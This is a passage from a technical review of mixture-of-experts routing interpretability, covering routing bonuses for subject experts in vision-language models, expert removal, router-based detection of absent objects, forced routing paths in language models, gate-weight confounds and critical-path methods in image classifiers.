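r is the expert's original score, s is the standard deviation of all the scores in that layer, and λ sets the strength, which was 0.5 for two of the models and 0.2 for the third. Suppose a token's eighth-highest score is 3.0, a maths expert outside the top eight has 2.4, and s is 1.6. The bonus of 0.8 lifts the maths expert to 3.2, so it replaces the expert that was eighth. If the router had given it a score of 1.0, the bonus would not have been enough. The router therefore still has a say, unlike in a harder version that raises every subject expert to the highest score in the layer. As a control, Xu and colleagues gave the same bonus to equally many random experts.

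They tested three models on six sets of problems. Three were text problems turned into images, in maths, chemistry and physics. The others contained diagrams, competition problems with pictures, and word problems told through scenes. Xu and colleagues report these average accuracies:

| Model | Unchanged | Bonus for random experts | Subject experts forced to the top | Bonus for subject experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
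| Kimi-VL | 28.65% | 27.84% | 29.38% | 31.01% |
| Qwen3-VL | 59.24% | 56.25% | 56.42% | 60.72% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.93% | 47.14% | 44.68% | 49.10% |

The bonus for subject experts raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points in all 18 combinations of model and problem set. The largest gain was Kimi-VL's on the diagram problems, from 35.41% to 38.58%. Some gains are very small, such as Qwen3-VL's in physics, where the increase from 75.58% to 76.74% is one more correct answer out of 86. The bonus strengths used were the ones that worked best on these same problems, which probably inflates the gains slightly.

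The choice of experts mattered. When Xu and colleagues chose experts for the diagram problems using grade-school arithmetic problems instead of matching ones, Qwen3-VL's gain shrank from 1.91 points to 0.25, and Llama 4 Scout got worse by 1.01 points. This is a stricter control than choosing experts at random, since many of those may be unsuited to any kind of maths.

### Does the gain show that images distract the router?

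The experiment shows that routing affects the answers and that favouring a subject's experts can improve them, but not that poor routing caused the original failures. A bonus for maths experts might help with maths problems in any form, and Xu and colleagues don't report testing it on the text versions. If accuracy on those improved just as much, the bonus would be helping the model reason in general rather than correcting for distraction by images.

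One result suggests this. On the diagram problems, Qwen3-VL was already more accurate with images (69.29%) than with text alone (67.26%), because the text left out some of what the diagrams showed. The bonus still helped, even though images did not lag behind text. On the handwritten version of the maths problems, where images did lag, the bonus closed only about a quarter of the gap. Xu and colleagues say that establishing strict causality would require more controlled interventions.

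Models without routing have the same problem. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller relative with no separate experts. It solved 75.5% of a set of maths problems presented as text and 70.9% presented as images, but 76.4% when it first copied out the text from the image and then worked from that copy. Since this model has no router, routing can't fully explain the gap.

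Lau and colleagues raised the image score to 82.4% by training the model on images of problems it had solved only as text. Training on the same problems as text raised the score to 79.3%, so a large part of the improvement came from the model getting better at maths in general.

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the gap to models reasoning less when the input is an image. Across their tests, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images. Shorter reasoning can't explain the beanstalk error, since the model wrote out every day's height before giving the wrong answer. But it might explain other errors, and a change in routing could help partly by making a model work in smaller steps. Sun and colleagues also found that changing the font could shift accuracy by up to 47 points, with handwriting lowering it the most. Xu and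 colleagues used a handwriting font for all three sets of rendered problems in their main experiment.

Rendered text is also an easy kind of image. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with pictures and found that accuracy fell much less when the pictures showed the written word than when they were natural images. Recognising what is in a photograph therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than reasoning about it, and a routing bonus for maths experts would not fix that.

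### Removing experts from image tokens

Xu and colleagues' bonus also applies while the model writes its answer, so the gains don't show whether the routing of image tokens was the problem. In *Lit Up but Not Needed*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of image and text routing by removing experts for image tokens only or for text tokens only.

They first identified experts that image tokens used more than ten times as often as text tokens did, and more than an average expert. Qwen3-VL had 727 of these, which received a quarter of all the routing choices for image tokens. The table shows how average accuracy on five sets of questions about images changed, in percentage points:

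| Model | Image-only experts removed | All experts off for image tokens | All experts off for text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | −0.8 | −3.0 | −45 |
| Kimi-VL | +1.8 | −2.0 | −37 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.0 | −25.5 | −37 |

Removing the same number of random experts from Qwen3-VL lowered its score by 2.4 points, so the experts that looked most visual mattered less to the score than random ones. The visual-looking experts still received patches showing the object in question at 2.7 times the rate expected from uniform routing, and background patches at 2.3 times. A routing map of these experts would highlight the object slightly, but the model could answer without them.

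Part of this specialisation comes from load balancing. Kimi-VL balances the load across its experts by adding a learned bias to each expert's routing score. When Ge and colleagues set these biases to zero, the number of image-only experts fell from 144 to 53, and accuracy on each set of questions changed by no more than the noise. In this model at least, load balancing created most of the experts that would look visual on a routing map.

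These results make it likely that the bonus works mainly through text tokens, in the question or the answer. Reading is an exception, since switching off the experts for image tokens lowered Qwen3-VL's scores by 10 to 12 points on questions about text in images. The results don't refute Xu and colleagues, who boosted experts for subjects rather than for images, and most of Ge and colleagues' questions needed only a short answer and little reasoning. Applying the bonus to image tokens and text tokens separately would show where it helps.

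### Predicting that an object is absent

Guo and colleagues studied questions with a false premise, such as "What color is the dog?" about a picture with no dog. Models often name a colour anyway. To detect these cases before the model answers, Guo and colleagues recorded how the router handles the word for the object ("dog" in this example). The word is a text token, but attention has already passed it information from the image.

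They take the router's softmax probabilities for all 128 experts in each of Qwen3-VL's 48 layers, including experts that the router didn't choose. If the object's name covers several tokens, they average over them. A linear classifier then turns these 6,144 numbers into a probability that the object is absent. They trained it on 20,000 pairs of images from GQA-Inpaint, each consisting of a photograph with the object and a copy with the object edited out, and tested it on another 5,776 pairs:

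| Input to the classifier | ROC-AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The word's vector before it meets the image | 0.5000 | 50.00% |
| The word's vector, averaged over all layers | 0.9979 | 98.06% |
| The word's vector in the last layer | 0.9980 | 98.16% |
| Routing probabilities from all layers | 0.9988 | 98.54% |

ROC-AUC is the chance that a random image without the object gets a higher score than a random image with it, so random guessing gives 0.5. The routing probabilities did slightly better than two of the obvious alternatives, but the word's vector in layer 3 alone reached an accuracy of 98.69%. The router computes its probabilities from these vectors, so the probabilities contain no information that the vectors lack. The advantage of the probabilities is that each one belongs to a named expert. However, no single expert mattered much, since the largest coefficient made up 0.164% of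 the total. The 128 probabilities from layer 2 were enough for an accuracy of 94.33%.

The detector did much worse on OBER, another collection of image pairs, where its ROC-AUC was 0.81. With the threshold chosen on GQA-Inpaint, it flagged 114 of the 115 images without the object, but also 79 of the 115 images with it.

How the collections were made may explain some of the drop. Yildirim, Baday and colleagues (*Inst-Inpaint*, 2023) produced the images without objects in GQA-Inpaint by erasing each object with the same editing network, so the detector may have learned to recognise traces of editing. By contrast, for the camera-captured part of OBER, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention*, 2025) photographed each scene before and after physically removing the object. The two collections also contain different scenes, so the drop alone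 doesn't prove that editing traces caused it. A useful control would be to erase a different object from the photograph and check whether the detector still detects the dog.

### Asking the model to look again

When the detector flags an image, Guo and colleagues run the model again with an instruction to verify that the object is there and to say so if it isn't. They checked the answers by hand for 120 pairs from GQA-Inpaint and the 115 from OBER. These are the results for Qwen3-VL:

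| Images | Ordinary answer | Second look if flagged | Second look every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-Inpaint, object absent | 37.17% | 82.50% | 83.17% |
| GQA-Inpaint, object present | 96.33% | 95.50% | 89.33% |
| GQA-Inpaint, all | 66.75% | 89.00% | 86.25% |
| OBER, all | 83.39% | 95.57% | 95.30% |

Most of the improvement comes from the instruction, which works nearly as well without a detector. Telling the model only to review the image carefully raised accuracy on flagged GQA-Inpaint images slightly, for an overall score of 67.67%. The detector helps by avoiding unnecessary second looks, which sometimes lead the model to abandon a correct answer. On GQA-Inpaint, this added 2.75 points and avoided half of the extra runs. On OBER, the detector flagged 84% of the images, so it avoided few extra runs, and its accuracy advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

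With its own detector, Gemma 4 improved from 80.00% to 93.42% on GQA-Inpaint and from 93.91% to 95.30% on OBER. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) proposes also using routing to flag false statements in text without images.

### A warning is not an explanation

A detector based on the routes can be useful even if the routes have no effect on the answer, as long as it is right often enough about whether the object is there. It flagged 119 of the 120 checked GQA-Inpaint images without the object, while only 37% of the model's ordinary answers were correct. The detector thus gave the same result whether the model answered that the object was missing or made up a colour for it, so the routes can't explain why the model did one rather than the other.

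Guo and colleagues say that the detector's coefficients don't measure the causal role of any expert. Changing certain routes with Xu and colleagues' bonus does change some answers, but this result doesn't identify which answers went wrong because of their routes.

The image pairs would allow a test of both at once. One could run the model on the picture without the dog, but give the word "dog" the routes it had in the picture with the dog and leave everything else unchanged. If the model then invented a colour more often than it did with routes from an unrelated pair, the routes would be part of the cause of the invented answer as well as a sign of it.

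## Changing the route by force: evidence from language models

The most detailed causal tests of routing come from text-only language models. Researchers have forced tokens onto chosen paths and removed experts one at a time or in groups, then measured how the output changed. Text suits these experiments because a word's role is easier to label than the content of an image patch. A language model also assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can detect effects too small to change what it writes.

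To force a meaningful route, researchers first need to know what the tokens that normally take it have in common, and they disagree about that.

### What an expert's inputs have in common

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde argue that an expert specialises in several small, unrelated subjects, which they call superposed specialisation. Text contains far more fine-grained subjects than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. Unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without much interference. Load balancing may add to the effect if a training batch covers only a few subjects.

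Their method has three steps:

1. For each expert, the researchers estimate how much removing each feature found by a sparse autoencoder would affect whether the router picks that expert, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. They collect passages in which one of these features is active, including some where the token went to the expert and some where it didn't.
3. A language model compares the passages and writes a description of when the router picks the expert.

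They applied this to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer. To measure how varied an expert's features are, they sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. In layer 20, an average expert's top 20 features fell into 11.3 groups, compared with one group for features on a single subject and about 16.6 for random features. One of the resulting descriptions combines spices and herbs with commands in the programming language C. The method may inflate the count somewhat because it assigns each feature to at most one expert, which could scatter related features across experts.

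Another language model then used the descriptions to predict which new passages contained tokens sent to the expert. The average F1 was 0.49, compared with 0.30 when using a list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens. Always predicting "yes" would score 0.26. The descriptions are clearly better than the lists, but they still lead to many wrong predictions.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They looked for the passages in which an expert changed a token's vector most, measured by the expert's gate weight times the size of its output. A language model then wrote a one-sentence label from the top 20 passages. Most labels scored above 0.8, and they describe narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in mathematical formatting or completing chemical names.

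Those scores come from an easier test. Half of its examples were positive, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. When Lasy and colleagues ran the same labelling method on their own test, it scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, a smaller model with 64 experts per layer. For OLMoE, 19% of the labels scored zero because they were too narrow. The two results can both be true because an expert's strongest outputs may all come from closing brackets while the router also sends it many other tokens.

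Herbst and colleagues also checked whether their labels predict an expert's influence on the output. For example, an expert for phrases like "the elephant in the room" should become active at the second "the" and favour "room". They tested 30 experts with 20 sentences each. In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors to the expected word, and in 80% of cases the router didn't pick it for sentences written for other experts. They describe this as capturing the true causal mechanics, but they calculated each expert's direct contribution and didn't test whether the remaining experts might have produced the same word without it.

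### From experts to paths

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, agree that single experts respond to unrelated things, but argue that paths through several layers have a clear meaning. Their main example is the colon, which takes visibly different paths through Qwen3-30B-A3B depending on whether it marks a data type in Python code, introduces a phrase, or separates hours from minutes. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a language model with as many layers and experts as Qwen3-VL.

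Ye and colleagues start their explanation with the fact that a router computes its scores by multiplying the token's vector by a matrix, so some changes to the vector cannot affect the scores. Suppose a vector has three numbers, and the router uses the first as expert A's score and the second as expert B's. The vectors (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) then get the same scores. Ye and colleagues split each vector into a part that determines the routing and a part that can't affect it. The chosen expert processes both parts, so two tokens with the same route can leave the layer with very different vectors.

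The part that determines routing changes quickly with depth. It predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time but the next layer's only about 35%. Each layer therefore seems to sort tokens by something different, and several coarse sortings in a row can isolate a narrow group. Ye and colleagues followed about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. English and Chinese words for "overseas" went through one path, while words for cholesterol and sugar went through another, along with the Spanish word for fat.

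Narrow groups are expected because nine choices among 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, so tokens that share a path must have been similar at all nine choices. The kind of similarity is more informative. When Ye and colleagues grouped tokens using only the part that determines routing, ten tokens from a group included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens. Groups based on the other part mostly repeated a single token, with an average of 1.1. This is good evidence that the middle-layer routers respond to more than a word's identity.

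Wang and colleagues are more sceptical that people can interpret these patterns. They trace specialisation to the geometry of the vectors, and conclude that understanding the experts is at least as hard as understanding the vectors. They compared which experts were activated by 60 models' solutions to 30 competition maths problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts. One model's solutions to different problems shared about as many, so the model that wrote a solution mattered roughly as much as the problem.

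In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading them. The experts differed once the model began to write an answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that vectors in late layers may represent what the model is about to write rather than the text it is reading. If so, the choice of experts in those layers could be a poor guide to the input, even if it is closely tied to the output.

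### Routing weight and causal effect

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tests, for routing between layers, the common assumption that a module with a large routing weight matters a lot. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to the token's vector, so all earlier outputs have equal weight. With attention residuals, each step instead uses a weighted average of earlier outputs, and a softmax computes the weights for each token. Plotting these weights shows which earlier layers each step draws on. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a much larger language model that uses the same idea.

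Javadov's model has 28 layers grouped into eight blocks. It reads a list of keys and values, then picks the value for one key from four answers. At each step, its information can come from four kinds of source: the original token vectors, the last finished block, older blocks, and the current block. To test a source, Javadov sets its weight to zero and rescales the rest:

α′ₛ = mₛαₛ / (m₁α₁ + m₂α₂ + …)

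αₛ is the original weight of source s, α′ₛ is its new weight, and mₛ is 0 for a removed source and 1 for the others. In the multilayer-network steps, the average weights of the four sources were 0.228, 0.085, 0.083 and 0.603. Removing the original token vectors leaves a total of 0.771. Dividing by that total gives new weights of 0, 0.110, 0.108 and 0.782. Without the rescaling, the step would also receive a smaller input, and the experiment couldn't tell the two changes apart.

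| Source removed | Average weight | Drop in log-probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original token vectors | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Last finished block | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The original token vectors mattered about five times as much as the current block, though they had less than half its weight. A drop of 6.38 in the natural log of the right answer's probability divides that probability by about 590, and a drop of 1.25 divides it by about 3.5.

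Part of this gap may come from averaging the weights over the whole depth of the network, since nearly all the effect of the original vectors came from the first third of the layers. Fewer sources exist that early, so the original vectors may have had much more than 0.228 of the weight in those layers. Comparing weight and effect layer by layer would be fairer. The experiment still shows that the average weight, the number people would be most tempted to plot, can rank the sources wrongly.

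Javadov also loaded an ordinary language model into the same code, so that it displayed routing weights although it had never learned any. A fixed formula produced them:

weight of the current block = e³ / (S − 1 + e³)

With five available sources (S = 5), the current block gets a weight of 20.1/24.1 = 0.83 and each of the others gets 0.04, regardless of the input text. The recorded weights matched this schedule, averaging 0.84 for the current block. Removing the current block still lowered accuracy from 56% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A route can therefore affect the answer without carrying any information about the input.

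### Removing experts

*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) similarly found that an expert's gate weight is a poor predictor of its effect. The study examined five layers in each of three language models. At 200 tokens per test, the researchers removed the active expert that ranked highest on a routing or activity statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the damage. An expert's frequency of use, average gate weight, output size and output variability all failed to reliably predict which removal did more harm. The gate weight for the particular token was a reliable predictor only in the last layer of OLMoE, and the effect there was slight.

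The likely reason is that the experts are redundant. Removing seven of the eight active experts from a single early or middle layer of OLMoE raised the average loss by less than 0.083, compared with 0.431 in the last layer. If almost every removal is harmless, no statistic can predict which ones are harmful. Engmann and colleagues used 200 tokens per test, so they can't rule out small effects. But *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) also reports only a weak correlation between router statistics and the damage from removing an expert.

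Removing whole groups of experts has a larger effect. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They chose a group of 16 experts for each of maths, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, based on how strongly the router favoured them for that material. They fixed these groups in advance, then removed each one and compared the damage with that from removing 16 random experts.

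Removing any group except the one for general reasoning had a real effect, but only the Arabic group clearly affected its own material far more than the rest. Without it, the model's perplexity on Arabic rose from 8.2 to 49. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) Arabic has its own script, which may make it unusually easy to separate. Removing the Spanish group also harmed Arabic, and removing the maths group also lowered scores in general reasoning. The inputs most often routed to a group therefore give some indication of what its removal will harm, but they don't reliably show which other abilities will be unaffected.

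### Moving a colon onto another path

Removing experts tests whether a model needs them. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, ran the opposite experiment, forcing tokens onto a path they wouldn't normally take. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B and built on the colon example:

1. They ran tokens with a known role, such as colons in clock times, through the model and recorded each token's top expert in every layer.
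2. In each layer, the most common of these became the target expert.
3. While the model wrote, they added a fixed bonus, usually 8, to the target's router score in a range of layers. The router still chose the other seven experts.

With Xu and colleagues' bonus for vision-language models, the router still influenced which experts were chosen, but Athmaram and colleagues used a bonus strong enough to rank the target expert first in every layer where it applies. As a control, they gave the same bonus to one random expert per layer.

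Forcing a colon from Python code onto the clock-time path made the model write strings of digits such as "188108824081" where it would normally have written a data type. Digits made up 79% of the text, compared with 9% under normal routing and 2% with the random path. The increase over normal routing was about ninefold, which is a very large effect. The paper reports a larger ratio, 44, because it compares the clock-time path with the random path, which suppressed digits.

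The path evidently controls something about the form of the text. It is less clear that the path represents clock times, because most of the examples are long digit strings that no clock would display. A path for digits in general would explain them at least as well.

Forcing a religion path, by contrast, made English religious words more probable but hardly changed the text the model wrote. Athmaram and colleagues built the path from Chinese words and tested it on 60 neutral English beginnings such as "Let me tell you about". Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the path couldn't work just by making the model repeat the words used to build it. The probability of English religious words rose to 7.1 times its value with a random path, and to 12.4 times for a second list of words.

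They suggest that each digit the model writes makes another more likely. Forcing the path for only the first four of twelve tokens raised digits to 60% of the text, well above the third that those four tokens could account for. So digits do seem to continue without further forcing once they start.

The concept path for religious words may have failed to change the text mainly for a simpler reason, which is that its effect was small in absolute terms. The total probability of these words rose about sevenfold, but only from about 0.12% to 0.83%. At that rate, the model would write about one religious word in every six continuations of 20 tokens. The same bonus raised the probability of tokens typical of clock times to 46%.

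Of nine concepts, only religion and money showed strong effects when their paths were forced, and law showed a weak one. Forcing the nature path lowered the probability of nature words and raised that of religious ones, so a path built from a concept's own tokens doesn't always favour that concept. Athmaram and colleagues tested whether having distinctive or rare words makes a concept easier to steer, but neither property explained the differences between concepts.

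The effects came mostly from the middle of the network. Forcing the clock-time path in the middle layers gave its typical tokens a probability of 0.42, compared with 0.08 in the early layers and 0.09 in the late ones. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes a similar pattern. Promoting middle-layer experts that a model often used for tasks in English improved its performance in other languages by 1 to 2%, while interventions outside the middle layers made performance worse.

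### The gate-weight confound

Adding a bonus to an expert's router score brings that expert into the selected group and also raises its gate weight. A large change in the output could therefore come from giving a single expert almost complete control of the layer, regardless of which one it is.

Suppose the target expert would have had a gate weight of 0.008 among the eight selected experts. Its odds against the other seven are 0.008/0.992, or about 0.0081. Adding 8 to its score multiplies these odds by e⁸ (about 2,981), raising them to about 24. Its new weight is about 24/25, or 0.96, which leaves 0.04 for the other seven.

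In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a naturally top-ranked expert has a weight of about 0.42, and the bonus raised the target expert's weight to about 0.96. This weight clearly affected the output. With a bonus of 6, the target already ranked first in every forced layer, yet raising the bonus to 8 increased the probability of the typical clock-time tokens from 0.14 to 0.46.

Athmaram and colleagues therefore forced either the religion expert or a random expert into each layer at a range of weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42, the religion experts raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times the normal level, while the random experts had no such effect. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the religion experts had no effect either. In another control, the full religion path raised the probability of religious words 3.7 times as much as random experts matched by how often the router used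 them, and 6.6 times as much as those matched by the size of their outputs.

These controls make it likely that the identity of the expert determines which words become more probable, while its weight determines by how much. They don't quite establish that the path has this effect at the weight the model normally gives it. The model rescales the weights after the researchers set them, so the nominal 0.42 became 0.55 and 0.125 became 0.27. The top expert's natural weight of 0.42 lies between 0.55, which worked, and 0.27, which didn't. The result at 0.55 was also uncertain on the second word list.

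Unlike Qwen, OLMoE doesn't rescale the weights of the selected experts to add up to one, so the same bonus raised their total weight from about 0.4 to 0.98. The clock-time path then had no effect on the share of digits in the text. When Athmaram and colleagues held the total weight at its natural level, that share rose from 0.04 to 0.28. However, only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time, and the unmodified model still assigned the text a very low probability.

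They also tested the opposite intervention by removing one target expert that the model had selected by itself, on 64 prompts per concept. They found no reliable difference from removing a matched expert, which is unsurprising given how little damage most single removals did in OLMoE. Forcing a path can therefore produce digits or religious words, but nobody has shown that the model normally relies on that path to produce them.

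### Expert identity and routing layout

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) tested single experts in a much simpler model. The model has eight layers of 1,024 tiny experts. Each expert responds to one direction in the token's vector and adds one fixed direction to it. Comparing the added direction with the model's vocabulary shows which words the expert favours. About 15% of the experts had one clear theme, such as European capitals or words for order in time.

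Steering the router towards an expert for time words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. Rewriting the output direction of an expert for place names lowered the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on unrelated prompts. This second intervention changes what the expert adds without changing the router, so it is good evidence that the expert itself causes the effect.

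In their test, blocking the place-name expert lowered the probability of place names by 23%, and blocking a random expert had no effect. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a random expert out of 1,024 is unlikely to be active on a given token, so blocking it usually changes nothing. An expert chosen at random from the active ones would be a better control.

In a companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) compared ways of arranging the routing. For instance, a token could go to twelve experts at once or to four experts in each of three rounds. After full training, five such layouts reached perplexities between 33.9 and 34.7. Even a router with fixed random settings reached 35.0, so the experts could learn to do useful work under almost any consistent assignment.

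*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that picking experts at random after training raised a model's perplexity by 1,667%, while keeping the router's choices but discarding its gate weights raised it by only 50%. Experts evidently adapt to the tokens they receive during training and can't easily take over other tokens later. Harm from changing the route therefore doesn't prove that the original route reflected a meaningful division, since experts trained with an arbitrary assignment would also depend on it.

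*RouteVerify* (2026) reports that, in each of nine models, changing the routes in one layer had weak effects and changing them in all layers had stronger ones. This helps to explain why removing a single expert is harmless while random routing makes performance collapse, because the rest of the network can often make up for one wrong choice but not for many.

### What carries over to images

V-MoE's router uses the same arithmetic, so some parts of a patch's vector can't affect the choice of expert there either. Two patches with the same colour on a routing map can still differ in ways that affect the experts' outputs. The results on routing weight are also a good reason not to assume that the patches or experts with the largest weights matter most, although vision models may differ from language models in how redundant their experts are.

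The gate-weight confound would affect image experiments because the selected weights in V-MoE, as in OLMoE, don't have to add up to one. If a patch normally has weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and a bonus changes them to 0.9 and 0.02, the total rises from 0.5 to 0.92. The experimenter would have to scale the new weights back to a total of 0.5 before comparing the results.

A distributed neural architecture would have the same problem, since a larger gate weight moves a patch's vector further towards the output of the module it goes to. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) describes a gentler intervention, which replaces a selected expert with an inactive one and lets the model recompute the gate weights, so the new expert's weight isn't artificially inflated.

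One could adapt Athmaram and colleagues' method to images by building a path from labelled patches, such as the heads of birds, and forcing other patches onto it. As controls, the experiment would need random paths and experts matched for use and output size. The middle layers may not be the best ones to change, because randomising a single V-MoE router did the most damage when that router was near the end of the network.

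Self-reinforcement doesn't carry over to an image classifier, which gives one answer and has no text of its own to continue. A small shift in probability would therefore change the answer only when two classes are close. For example, multiplying a class's odds by seven would change the answer if it raised the class's probability from 30% to 75%, but not if it raised it from 0.1% to 0.7%. An image experiment should report the probabilities as well as the top label.

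Javadov's test would be easier to transfer because *XAttnRes* (2026) already uses attention residuals in networks that segment medical images. Removing one source at a time and rescaling the rest would show which stages the segmentation depends on. Doing this separately for each image region could also show whether, for example, an organ's outline depends on earlier stages than its interior does.

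## Input-dependent paths in networks that have no router

A router's record lists the modules that ran, but not which units inside them affected the answer or what the unrouted parts of the network contributed. Both could also differ from image to image. Networks without a router are well suited to studying these differences because every unit runs on every image. Researchers have identified a separate path for each image in such networks by working out afterwards which units the classification depended on.

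### The smallest set of channels that keeps the answer

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, looked for the smallest part of a trained classifier that still gives the same answer for one photograph. They worked mainly with VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers and about 4,000 channels. Each channel is a map of where one learned pattern occurs in the image. Their method multiplies each channel by a number called a control gate, then adjusts the gates to minimise this loss:

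loss = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …) + γ · (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

pᵢ is the full network's probability for class i, qᵢ is the probability with the gates in place, and λⱼ is the gate on channel j, which can't be negative. The first part of the loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. With γ = 0.05, the second part adds 0.05 for every gate that stays at 1, which pushes a gate towards zero unless its channel helps enough with the match.

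All gates start at 1. The method adjusts them 30 times, then keeps the set of gate values with the lowest loss among those that preserve the network's top class. The channels with gates above zero form the image's path. The network's weights never change.

A router computes its gate weights before the modules run, but this method fits the control gates to an answer the network has already given, so the path almost certainly carries information about that answer.

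Wang and colleagues' paths kept an average of 13.51% of the channels in VGG-16, 12.02% in ResNet-50 and 22.43% in AlexNet, all of which are image classifiers. A simpler method, which repeatedly removed the least active channels until the network's answer changed, kept 89% in VGG-16.

To test whether the paths mattered, Wang and colleagues returned to the full network and switched off the 1% of channels in each path that had the largest gates. Accuracy fell by 33.84%, even though these were only about five channels, or 0.13% of the total. Switching off the same number of the most active channels would show whether gates identify important channels better than activity does.

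The paths also reflected the layout of the photographs. Among pictures of tench, a kind of fish, one cluster of similar paths came from side views of the fish and another from squatting anglers holding one. A third came mostly from pictures that were hard to classify, including a rotated one. The path for a picture of a tench may therefore depend partly on the person holding it.

In another experiment, faint noise made the network classify a tabby cat as a car wheel. The noisy image's path resembled the original cat's in the early layers and car-wheel paths in the later ones. Some resemblance to car-wheel paths is expected, since the method fits each path to the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

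### Paths through inactive units

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that a path can preserve the network's answer without containing what the network used to reach it. Units in these networks output zero unless their total input is positive. A unit at zero contributes nothing to the answer, but removing other units can switch it on, so the path may rely on units that contributed nothing in the full network.

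Suppose unit A outputs 1 when the picture contains a beak. Unit B outputs 2 − 3A, or zero if that is negative, and the score for "bird" is 2A + B. With a beak, A is 1, B is 0 and the score is 2. Removing A raises B to 2 and leaves the score at 2. A path containing only B therefore preserves the score, although B was inactive on the original picture.

Khakzar and colleagues built a greedy pruning method to produce this failure on purpose. It estimates how much each unit affects the answer, removes the weakest unit that is still active, and repeats. Inactive units, which ordinary pruning would remove first, stay in place and can switch on later. When 10% of VGG-16's units remained, about 69% of those had been inactive on the original image.

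This shows that the pruning goal has bad solutions, but not that Wang and colleagues' method usually finds them. When the method started with all gates set to 1, as it usually does, only about 8% of the units it selected had originally been inactive. Random starting gates gave paths further from the originally active units. Khakzar and colleagues think the usual start explains why the earlier paths looked meaningful. If so, much of the paths' quality comes from the starting values rather than the pruning goal.

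It also means that one image can have several paths that preserve its answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where different extraction settings or prompts can produce different but equally valid circuits (small parts of a network that perform a task). A router's log doesn't have this problem because there is only one record of what ran.

Another way to get a single path is to build the selection into the network. In *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) added a small selector to each layer that chooses filters before they run. But they trained the selections to predict the class label, so a link between path and class doesn't show that an ordinary network would develop such a link.

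### Selecting units by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues instead rank the units by their contribution to the answer and keep the highest. They estimate the contribution in two ways. The simpler estimate is:

contribution = |a · g|

a is the unit's output, and g is how fast the class score changes as that output changes. The product approximates how much the score would change if the unit's output were set to zero. The other estimate averages g while the output rises from zero to its actual value. Both give an inactive unit a contribution of zero, so neither can select B on the picture with the beak.

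The two estimates can still disagree about A. The simpler one gives A a contribution of 1 × 2 = 2, while the averaged one gives it zero because the score is 2 with or without A. A had a direct effect on the score, but B would have made up the difference if A had been removed. The same can happen with redundant experts.

Ranking single units can also hide opposing effects. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) describes an active unit in a digit classifier that had little net effect because its later pathways cancelled each other out.

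To see what the paths contained, Khakzar and colleagues restricted VGG-16 to the path for a photograph of figs, then searched for an image that produced the largest response. With only 2% of the units left, contribution-based paths produced images of figs. Most pruning-based paths produced something like noise, but Wang and colleagues' method with its usual start was an exception. These images are selected examples, and some of the fig-like detail could come from the network's weights.

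Khakzar and colleagues also used the paths to find important image regions. They held every unit outside the path at its original output, so small changes to the pixels could affect the class score only through the path. They then calculated how strongly each pixel affected that score, which gave an importance map.

They tested these maps in ResNet-50. In one test, they removed the least important pixels first and measured how much the output changed. In another, they removed the most important pixels and retrained the network to see how well it could still classify the pictures. The table gives a summary score for each test, and lower is better in both:

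| How the map was made | Least important pixels removed, ImageNet | Most important pixels removed, bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler estimate, applied to pixels | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Simpler estimate, applied to units | 0.010 | 0.117 |
| Averaged estimate, applied to pixels | 0.041 | 0.242 |
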